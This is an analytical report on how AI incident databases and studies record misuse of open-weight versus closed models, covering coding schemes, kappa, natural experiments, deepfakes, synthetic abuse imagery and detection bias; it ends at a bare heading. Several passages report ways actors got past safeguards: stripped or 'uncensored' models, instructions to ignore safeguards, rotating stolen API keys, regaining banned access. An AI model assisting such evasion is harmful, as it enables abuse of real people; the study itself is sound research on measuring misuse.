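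The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entries have fields for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but no field for the model. One entry, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), calls AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots gave information that "facilitates these harms". Information can make an attack easier without being necessary for it. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

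In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework that governments and companies can use to report AI incidents. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory. The seven cover basics such as what happened and how serious the harm was, so a report can be complete without saying how the actor accessed the model.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a narrower tracker, which by July 2026 contained more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation's director cites these totals in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) and argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology. But Hadley doesn't say how many of the cases involved such a model, or whether any attack would have failed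 without AI. A list of the tools would not show how users accessed the models either.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), gives a much lower count of at least eleven plots involving generative AI. The totals don't conflict, because ICCT counted only plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed several such cases, including a school stabbing in Finland, and found it difficult to determine what specific difference AI had made in each.

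| Database | Model name | Version, access route and alteration | Evidence | AI's causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Listed if known | No fields | Text of each report | But-for test for AI as a whole |
| CSET's coding | Free text | No fields | The same reports, with coders' notes | Yes, no or maybe |
| MIT's tracker | No category | No categories | The same reports | Possible causes, listed by a language model |
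| OECD's monitor | Only in the summary | No fields | News articles | Explanation written by AI |
| Tech Against Terrorism's tracker | Total number of tools published | Not in the published totals | Public cases | "Operational assistant" |

### Unknown models and shared labels

Sources often don't name the model. The AI Incident Database's editors used to label such incidents "Unknown large language model". The label grouped incidents that otherwise had little in common, such as a romance scam that cost a woman NZ$375,000 (Incident 938), the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs (1104), a Deloitte report for the Australian government with invented citations (1193) and a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer (1373). A search for the label would also miss incidents filed under a second label, "Unknown generative AI tools".

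An "unknown" label can also go out of date. In its corrected report, released in October 2025, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This identified both the model and the access route, but the database entry for the incident still had the "unknown" label in 2026.

Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to avoid "unknown" labels and make removing the old ones a high priority. An editor should enter a general class, such as "chatbots", if the sources support it, and otherwise leave the system unnamed. This stops the database from grouping unrelated incidents as if they involved one system. But a missing name could mean that the sources didn't identify the system or that nobody checked, and editors who update an old entry for other reasons don't have to research its systems. MIT's severity scale has a similar flaw. Its "negligible" rating includes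 incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a reader can't distinguish small harm from unreported harm.

Naming the model does not solve the problem if several models had different roles. Incident 939 concerns "Peer Review", a tool allegedly built by people linked to the Chinese state to monitor criticism of the government on Western social media. The tool was believed to run on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model. OpenAI discovered it because a developer had allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. The entry lists OpenAI models, ChatGPT and LLaMA together as implicated systems.

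Researchers counting misuse of either open-weight or closed models would be right to include Incident 939, but they couldn't tell from its labels that one model probably did the monitoring while another helped fix the software. The entry also leaves open whether the operators ran Llama on their own machines or rented it.

Editors sometimes record the access route, but not in a form that is easy to search. In Incident 898, criminals used stolen credentials to run models on cloud services. The implicated systems include "Azure-hosted LLMs", "AWS Bedrock-hosted models" and "Anthropic Claude (v2/v3)". Only the first two of these names include the route. Anyone searching for every incident involving a hosted model would have to guess all the names that editors had invented.

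### How an error spreads

The OECD monitor's entry *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* states that thousands of open models "are being exploited by hackers" for crimes such as scams and phishing. The underlying research, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, documents no such crime. SentinelLABS and the company Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 computers running Ollama that outsiders could reach. They described what an attacker could do with these machines, and Reuters wrote of "potentially illicit use cases". The OECD monitor omitted "potentially" and classified the findings as an incident with realised harm, though it acknowledged that the article described no single event.

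The entry also lists "removed safety features" as a cause. SentinelLABS had found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. Such instructions do not alter the weights, and a user can also give them to a hosted model. A criminal who used one of the exposed machines would not have needed a copy of the weights, because the machine's owner had already downloaded them.

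In the Unit 42 case, the record changed in the other direction, from precise to vaguer. Unit 42 found that the hacker's agent had sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API. Some later accounts stressed that DeepSeek's weights are open, which is true but irrelevant to how the hacker used the model. Others said incorrectly that the model ran locally.

An editor working from one of those accounts could easily record, wrongly, that the incident involved a local copy of the model. MIT's classifier reads the reports in the AI Incident Database, so it would start from the same mistake, and an analyst who found the claim in both places might think two sources had confirmed it. Atherton and McGregor reduce this risk by telling editors to prefer primary documents and avoid rewritten news stories. However, editors can attach later articles to the same incident, so a false statement may remain in the file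 beside the correct one.

Policymakers have relied on a bad count before. In January 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a year, despite having legal authority to search them. He used the figure to argue that technology companies should help the police get into encrypted devices. That May the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI had drawn on three databases and had counted many devices repeatedly because of programming errors.

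Anyone who adds up the totals from several AI incident databases could repeat the FBI's double counting, because MIT's tracker contains the AI Incident Database's incidents and the OECD's monitor covers many of the same events. Even one database can count an event twice, since Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign and for a notable attack within it. A correct FBI count would still not have shown how many investigations failed because investigators couldn't get a locked phone's contents. Likewise, a count of incidents involving open-weight models doesn't show how many needed the weights.

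### A short coding scheme

Seven fields would preserve most of what an investigator learns.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and version |
| Access route | Local copy, rented machine, another company's API, developer's API, reseller or stolen account |
| Alteration | Altered weights, special instructions only, or no alteration |
| Evidence | The type of evidence for each of the three fields above, and who first reported it |
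| Alternatives tested | Each model or service that somebody tried, with the date and result |
| Verdict | One of the graded verdicts, with the outcome and counterfactual it refers to |
| Confidence | Low, moderate or high, with a reason |

Coders can enter "unknown" in any field, but they should add whether the sources lacked the information or an investigator looked and could not tell. They should enter "no" only when they have positive evidence for it. If nobody examined the model, the alteration field should be "unknown", because "no alteration" would wrongly suggest that the released version had been enough for the actor.

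The Unit 42 case needs two sets of codes, one for the autonomous attacks that failed and one for the break-ins that succeeded.

| Field | Autonomous attacks | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek; version unknown, not in the report | Unknown; investigators could not establish whether AI helped |
| Access route | Developer's API | Unknown |
| Alteration | No alteration of the weights | Unknown |
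| Evidence | Configuration files and session logs that Unit 42 recovered | Codex had access to the exploit folders, but no chat logs survive |
| Alternatives tested | None in a replay | None in a replay |
| Verdict | Weights not used | No verdict, because AI use is not established |
| Confidence | High, because the logs record the route | Not applicable |

The hacker could not have altered the weights on DeepSeek's servers, so the access route is the evidence for "no alteration". OpenAI's refusals do not belong under "alternatives tested" because nobody has established that they involved the same tasks. A single database row for the whole incident would make the well-documented route of the failed attacks appear to apply to the successful ones too.

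For incidents known only from news reports, these fields would probably mostly contain "unknown", and editors might object to the work of adding them. But an explicit "unknown" takes seconds to enter, and if a database listed 80% of access routes as unknown, people would at least be less likely to treat the other 20% as typical.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people can read the same report and code it differently. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

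κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used every code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

Suppose two coders classify the access route in 100 incidents.

| | Second coder: local | Second coder: hosted | Second coder: unknown | Total |
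|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: local | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First coder: hosted | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder: unknown | 4 | 10 | 60 | 74 |
| Total | 6 | 20 | 74 | 100 |

The raters agree on 2 + 10 + 60 = 72 of 100 incidents, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.72. Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.20² + 0.74², or about 0.59. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.32, which is poor for a database field that might influence legislation.

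If the database merged "hosted" and "unknown" into "not local", the coders would agree on 92 incidents out of 100. Kappa would still be only 0.29, because almost everything would be "not local" and chance alone would produce 89% agreement. The coders would still agree on only two of the ten incidents that at least one of them coded as local. A database that reports only percentage agreement could therefore look reliable even though its count of local copies is very unreliable.

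Kappa measures agreement between coders, so a high value doesn't show that their codes are correct. Two coders who both read that DeepSeek ran locally in the Unit 42 case would agree and both be wrong. Coders should therefore work from the original report where one exists, and a third person should check a sample of the codes against the underlying evidence.

### Reports that the law requires

Developers must report some incidents to governments, and these reports could in principle be better records than news articles. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. It does not have to state the access route or whether anybody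 had altered the weights.

Few cases of misuse would qualify anyway. The most relevant category, harm from a "catastrophic risk", involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The clinic extortion and the known BOSSAI thefts both fall far below these thresholds. Another category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but downloading weights that the developer has published is presumably authorised.

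A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting members of the public submit reports, so an investigator who found a local copy could file one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar definition and requires similar report contents, but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Publishing the weights does not exempt them. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice are also expected to give much more detail, including the model involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the cause that covers inputs, outputs and any safeguards that failed. A thorough report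 would usually reveal the access route, though the code has no separate item for it.

The code suggests that developers consult police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for misuse they cannot see. A developer may therefore depend on the same accounts that misreported the Unit 42 case. If DeepSeek had learned of that case from an article saying its model ran locally, it would have had little reason to search its own API logs.

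## Comparing patterns across many incidents

A database entry describes only one actor, even if it is coded perfectly. With many entries, an analyst can compare the months before and after a model's weights were released, or compare people who had the weights with people who did not. The analyst can then estimate how many incidents the weights added, but cannot identify which ones.

The most convincing comparisons come from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes access for only some people. The physician John Snow used one to study a cholera epidemic in London in 1854. One water company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while a competitor that supplied many of the same streets had not. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, the competitor's customers suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 among customers of the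 company that had moved its intake. Because most residents had not chosen their supplier, the water was the most likely explanation. People who misuse AI do choose their models, so a simple comparison between users of open-weight and closed models is much less reliable.

### Before-and-after comparison and difference-in-differences

Suppose Heron's developer sells only API access until 1 April, then publishes the weights. Investigators record 40 incidents of Heron misuse in the quarter before the release and 70 in the quarter after. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 30 extra incidents to the weights, which assumes that the count would otherwise have stayed at 40. That is hard to believe while AI use is growing.

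Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group that the event did not affect. Here the comparison group is Kestrel, an invented model of similar ability that is still available only through an API.

| Model | Incidents before 1 April | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, weights published | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Kestrel, API only | 40 | 55 | +15 |

The estimate is 30 − 15 = 15 extra incidents, or about 21% of Heron's 70. It depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that misuse of the two models would have risen equally without the release. Nobody can check this directly, but an analyst can see whether the two counts rose together in the year before the release.

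The method also assumes that the release did not affect Kestrel, which could easily be false. Suppose both models would have had 60 incidents without the release, but five people who would have misused Kestrel downloaded Heron instead. The two models then have 125 incidents in total rather than 120, so the release added only five, a third of the estimate. Switching is very likely when the models are good substitutes. Both methods also need investigators to find the same share of incidents throughout.

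### Sexual deepfakes

The strongest evidence that open weights mattered concerns sexual deepfakes and synthetic child abuse imagery. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces their role to 2022. In April, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 behind an API, with filtered training data and checks on prompts and outputs. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual images of particular people at scale. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, and altered versions became common tools for making such images.

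The two models differed in both training data and access, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. Later versions of Stable Diffusion help because Stability AI published all their weights but filtered sexual images from the training data of only one generation. Kamachee and colleagues searched for each generation on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

| Generation | Training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Search results for three explicit terms |
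|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Weakly filtered | 37,075 | Over 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Sexual images filtered out | 186 | 128 |
| SDXL (2023) | Filtering not disclosed | 19,015 | Over 300,000 |

Downloadable weights were therefore not enough to make a model popular for sexual images. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since users also complained that version 2 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists.

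Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted model variants trained to depict a particular person. They found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. At least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For closer study, Hawkins and colleagues selected 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names indicated that they were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open-weight image generator. They read each model's name and description, and classified about 2,080 as deepfake models, of which 96% depicted women. They generated no images and could not tell from the labels how many models were meant for sexual use. Of the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy" and only 0.1% "nsfw", but creators may have avoided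 such words because of the sites' rules.

About 80% of the "Celebrity" models were adapters, small files that change how a base model behaves. An adapter is useless without the base model, so somebody has to hold the weights, but not necessarily the person making the images. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters using its site in 2024, and many of those people may never have had a local copy of the base model.

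Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The timing suggests that the release led people to make more deepfake models. But Flux also produced better images than earlier open models, and Hawkins and colleagues say the sites cannot provide the number of intimate images people made.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some remained for almost five months despite requests to remove them. The ban clearly made the models harder to find, but without a count of the images people made before and after it, nobody can say how much abuse it prevented.

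For video, Kamachee and colleagues started with ten open-weight model families that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each family's name on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives the two leading families' shares of the results, with their shares of non-sexual results in brackets.

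| Search | Alibaba's Wan 2.x | Stable Video Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions on sexual Reddit forums | 40% (16%) | 46% (24%) |
| Sexual models on Civitai and the archive | 62% (41%) | 8% (9%) |
| Sexual videos on Civitai | 94% (91%) | No data |

Most people on Civitai used Wan, which accounted for 94% of the sexual videos there and 91% of the other videos. Its share of sexual videos is therefore weak evidence of a special link with sexual content. The Reddit figures are better evidence, though they count mentions rather than videos, and most of the content may not depict real people.

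The study also cannot show that open-weight models caused more of this harm than closed ones, because its main sample contained no closed models. Kamachee and colleagues made one separate comparison, with xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine. In November 2025 it accounted for 12.7% of the mentions on the sexual forums, well below its share on the other forums, but that result was badly out of date a few weeks later.

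### Synthetic child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The new figures exclude video (InternetUA, 2026, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*).

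Measuring from 2025 exaggerates the increase, because that was a low year for still images. The totals in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* imply that it found about 7,000 still images in 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and some offenders may have moved from pictures to video. The IWF also says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

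Several developers released open-weight video models in 2025, and the IWF says this "may also have contributed" to the increase in videos. The timing fits, and analysts report that offenders adopted the new models immediately. But the IWF does not record which model made each video, and no comparison group shows what would have happened without the releases.

Identifying an image as synthetic is already difficult. The IWF relies on visible mistakes or on what a victim says, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), and its analysts sometimes recognise a real child in a scene that never took place. In the first half of 2026, its helpline for under-18s received 420 reports of imagery the child believed was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Those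 figures include ordinary photo editing and do not show which tools were used.

*Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders, based mainly on reading offenders' forums and occasionally on an image's metadata. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such material, but they cite the IWF and Hawkins and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. The claim is credible because IWF analysts see these discussions every day, but it is an observation about forums, and nobody has measured what share of the images came from open-weight models.

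### The Grok episode

Grok shows what can happen when a closed service allows sexual images of real people, which no version of Stable Diffusion can show. Grok's account on X, the social network that xAI owns, would edit a photograph when a user asked and post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in photographs.

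Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Three groups estimated how many were sexualised. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose figures also appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Another estimate comes from the research group AI Forensics and Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*.

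| Analysis | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total; 101 were sexualised images that probably depicted children |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

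The estimates differ partly because the CCDH included men and counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear. It extrapolated from the 101 images of children to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could matter more. Grok's own account posted the pictures, so investigators know which model made them and how users reached it. The evidence on this point is much weaker for the forums.

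The episode shows that people did not need downloadable weights to make sexualised images of real people in enormous numbers. The scale probably depended on hosted access, because anyone on X could request an image by writing a post, and many who did would never have installed a model. The monotonicity assumption leaves out these users, who succeed with a hosted service but would fail with the weights.

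xAI could also restrict the service. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that its app and website still made sexual content in private. Their figures do not show how many users turned to other tools.

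### What still seemed to depend on the weights

The best argument that an incident required downloadable weights used to be that it involved a picture of a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues relied on this argument in 2024 when they judged the marginal risk considerable. By 2026 it no longer held for a single edited picture, because Grok could make one from a single photograph without fine-tuning. An adapter can still place the same person in any number of new scenes, and its owner can keep using it after a provider tightens its rules.

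Illegal content did not always require downloadable weights either. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an IWF finding that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The evidence that offenders needed downloadable weights is much stronger when they trained a model on photographs of abuse. In December 2025, IWF analysts found a dark web forum offering 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. A commercial fine-tuning service would have had to accept illegal photographs as training data, so it is hard to see how offenders could have made those models without downloadable weights.

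Some offenders also want privacy. The IWF has seen forums advise members against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, and even ban people who try to use them, because a provider could trace users. This is unusually direct evidence of why people choose a local copy, but it applies to members of those forums, who take great care to stay anonymous, and clearly not to people who asked Grok for pictures in public posts. The forum members' motive was concealment, so some of them might have used a hosted service if they had no alternative.

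### Two changes in access in mid-2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 could serve as natural experiments for hacking and fraud. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, after first selling API access. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing misuse before and after either event.

The suspension removed a closed service, so it could show how easily attackers replace one. If misuse had stayed level, that would suggest they had good substitutes, but it wouldn't show whether those were local copies or other APIs. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, far too short a time to establish how much misuse was normal.

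Kimi K3 is more promising because the model stayed the same while the ways to access it changed. The API-only period is a real example of the conditions that would exist if a developer never released the weights. However, it lasted at most 11 days if Moonshot kept to its schedule, and attackers may take months to adopt a model. An increase in misuse after the release would also reflect the use of both local copies and new hosted services. The increase might be small anyway, since the hosted version had attempted offensive tasks in government tests.

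Repetition would make the evidence more convincing. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model, and Moonshot planned a gap of 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If misuse of each model rose soon after its weights came out, while misuse of closed models did not, coincidence would become a poor explanation. A study would need:

- the date of each act of misuse, since investigators may discover it months later
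- the access route, and whether anyone had altered the model
- weekly counts of blocked requests and banned accounts from the developer and from other hosts
- failed attempts as well as successful ones
- the same records for a model whose access did not change
- a measure of how hard investigators were looking in each period.

It would also need enough incidents. If incidents happen independently and the two periods are equally long, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the usual 5% significance level when the earlier period contains about

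n = 7.84(2 + r) / r²

incidents, where r is the proportional increase.

| True increase in misuse | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 24 |
| 50% | About 80 |
| 20% | About 430 |

Difference-in-differences needs more cases than a design without a comparison group, because the comparison group adds random variation. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker contained just over 30 public cases, so a study of terrorist misuse could detect only a very large effect. Deepfakes and fraud are common enough that studies of them could detect smaller effects.

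### Counts of stripped models

Models are much easier to count than incidents. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

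These totals depend heavily on the search. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, more than the July 2026 count, because it searched for a wider range of words, including "roleplay". Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that stripped models were becoming rarer. More than half of the 8,608 repositories were in a format designed for home computers, and one altered model can appear several times in different sizes.

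Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many people account for the downloads, and someone who rents a new machine each day may download the same model each day. A company that downloads a model once can serve it to thousands of customers without adding to the count.

The counts also don't measure how people use the models. Stokel-Walker notes that removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean that someone designed it for attacks, and security researchers have legitimate uses for such models. Michigan Public found only anecdotal evidence of use, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room and several X accounts whose users said they had made pornography.

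For the same reasons, the number of stripped models is a poor measure of the effect of a release. A stripped copy of Kimi K3 could not exist until someone outside Moonshot had the weights, so the count would have risen from zero after the release even if nobody had misused the model. But if a listing's upload date shows that a stripped model was on Hugging Face before a crime, a hosting company could have been offering it by then, and the investigator should check whether one was.

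## Why the evidence is hard to observe

Incident counts include only misuse that somebody noticed, and misuse of a hosted model is usually easier to notice than misuse of a local copy. If few confirmed incidents required downloadable weights, either few such incidents happened or few were noticed.

### Three gaps in the evidence

Some incidents are never reported. If the extortionist in the clinic case had written to only a few patients and they had all paid without telling anyone, no database would include the crime. Victims who do report an attack may not suspect that AI was involved.

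In other incidents, investigators find signs of AI but cannot identify the model or how the actor reached it. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's makers don't know about) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit got past the second login step in a widely used administration tool. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google did not believe the attackers had used its own model, Gemini, but did not identify which model they had used. The model could have been another company's closed model, a hosted open-weight model or a local copy, so the incident can't be classed under any of the three.

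Investigators cannot observe what the actor in any incident would have done without downloadable weights. Even a complete recording of an extortionist's screen would show only what happened. Better records would reveal more incidents and more access routes, but investigators would still have to infer whether the actor needed the weights.

### What providers can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of deceptive dating apps. All of them involved a hosted closed model, because that is what Anthropic sells and can monitor. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical, so the report can't show what share of AI misuse involves closed models.

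A model provider can sometimes see harm being prepared. Anthropic, for example, may detect an influence operation while the operators are still planning the campaign and writing posts. It can't see what happens after the posts are published, so it relies on public research and other companies' data to learn whether anyone read them. If the operators run a local copy of a model, no provider sees the preparation, and investigators have to start from the published posts.

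Providers also miss some misuse of their own services. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. In another case, a platform for life scientists reached Claude through a service that did not retain the content of requests. After a safety filter blocked a request, Anthropic investigated and banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

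A company that hosts open-weight models may have no team looking for misuse, so misuse through that company can be nearly as hard to see as misuse of a local copy. Unequal detection can therefore distort a comparison between open-weight and closed models even if none of the actors downloaded weights.

Misuse of a local copy comes to light mainly when police seize a computer, somebody leaks files or the actor makes a mistake. AI providers' threat reports can't show how many attackers have switched to local models, because those who switched would no longer appear in them. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a comment on an OpenAI threat report, the security expert Schneier (2025) predicted that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that providers would no longer be able to see them. This prediction was at least too sweeping, since providers were still catching plenty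 of attackers in 2026.

### Samples built from hackers' mistakes

Two investigations in 2026 relied on hackers' own files. In one, published in August, Cisco Talos studied hackers' prompt logs. A Talos researcher said the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The article describes the models in the logs as mostly closed, which is partly because Talos was looking for logs from cloud-based tools.

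Even these files are incomplete. Talos recovered a French-speaking hacker's instructions to an AI tool, along with data apparently stolen from 54 systems, but no conversation. A Turkish-speaking hacker used AI to manage servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations connects the AI to the cryptocurrency-mining software the hacker ran on other people's machines. A Spanish-speaking hacker switched to an "uncensored" model after another model refused to look for weaknesses in Telegram apps. That switch could be valuable evidence that someone needed altered weights, but Talos does not identify the uncensored model or say where it ran.

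In October the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that used AI agents. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two groups had sophisticated software for directing the agents and two had simpler software, but even the latter broke into numerous organisations. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of WIRED's article on the research, reports that all four groups had left their AI infrastructure open on web servers. They had mostly used Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and almost always older versions. One group combined Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The summary does not specify how the groups accessed DeepSeek's models, so its mentions of DeepSeek are not evidence that they had local copies.

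Both companies therefore studied people who had failed to secure their own files. A more careful hacker would be less likely to leave a server open, and might also prefer a local model because no provider could keep a record of its use. If so, both samples contain too few local users. This bias is uncertain because someone who runs a model on their own server has one more server they could leave exposed. The BOSSAI operator used local models and was still found through a server.

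Attackers' mistakes also reveal hosted use that providers did not stop. A security company discovered an attack on at least nine Mexican government agencies by finding the attackers' unsecured conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, according to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article.

### How unequal detection changes the count

Suppose 100 incidents involve API access and another 100 involve a local copy. If investigators detect 40 of the API incidents and 5 of the local ones, local copies account for 5 of the 45 known incidents, or 11%, but half of all incidents.

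An analyst can work backwards from the known incidents with the detection ratio, r, which is the detection rate for API incidents divided by the rate for local ones. If s is the local share of known incidents, then

local share of all incidents = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

| Detection ratio | Local share of all incidents, if it is 11% of known ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 50% |
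| 16 | 67% |

Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for AI misuse, so the same 45 incidents are compatible with every row. The small sample adds more uncertainty. With 5 local incidents out of 45, the 95% interval for the local share of known incidents runs from about 4% to 24%. Even if the ratio were known to be exactly 8, the interval for the local share of all incidents would run from about 24% to 72%.

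Changes in detection can also look like changes in behaviour. If providers started to detect 60% of API incidents and nothing else changed, the local share of known incidents would fall from 11% to 8%, and criminals would seem to be giving up local copies. If police instead seized more computers and found ten local incidents rather than five, the share would rise from 11% to 20%.

Investigators can also underestimate the share of local users who needed the weights, because people who use a local copy to stay hidden may be harder to detect. Suppose 20 of 100 local users needed a local copy for that reason, and investigators detect 1% of them and 6% of the other 80. They would detect five local incidents on average, but only about one in 25 of those would involve someone who needed the weights, compared with one in five among all local users.

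### What a lack of confirmed cases can support

Suppose investigators examine 30 incidents thoroughly and find none that required downloadable weights. The formula for failed replay attempts then gives a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the share of all incidents that required them. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides three by the number of cases, gives 10%.

The calculation assumes that the 30 incidents are representative and that the investigators would have recognised every case that required the weights. If they would have recognised only half of those cases, the upper limit doubles to 19%. If the evidence in 20 of the 30 incidents is too poor to decide, only ten remain and the limit is 26%, provided those ten resemble the rest. Without that assumption, all 20 undecided incidents could have required the weights.

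An unrepresentative sample gives no upper limit. If all 30 incidents came from Anthropic's threat reports, the finding that nobody needed a local copy of the model couldn't be used to estimate how often AI misuse in general requires one, because everyone in the sample used Claude through a server. The number of hacking incidents that investigators have examined thoroughly enough is probably much closer to zero than to 30, since published investigations rarely test the alternatives.

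The less likely investigators were to confirm that an incident required downloadable weights, the weaker a lack of confirmed cases is as evidence that there were none. Even if 20 incidents had required the weights, investigators might not have confirmed any of them.

| Chance of confirming each incident | Chance of confirming none of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 40% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

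If each incident has a 40% chance of being confirmed and none has been, then 20 such incidents almost certainly did not happen. If the chance is 1%, investigators would probably confirm none of the 20 even if they all happened. For local use, a figure near the bottom of the table seems more realistic, because somebody has to detect the incident, identify the model and then test the alternatives.

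### Low risk or poor visibility

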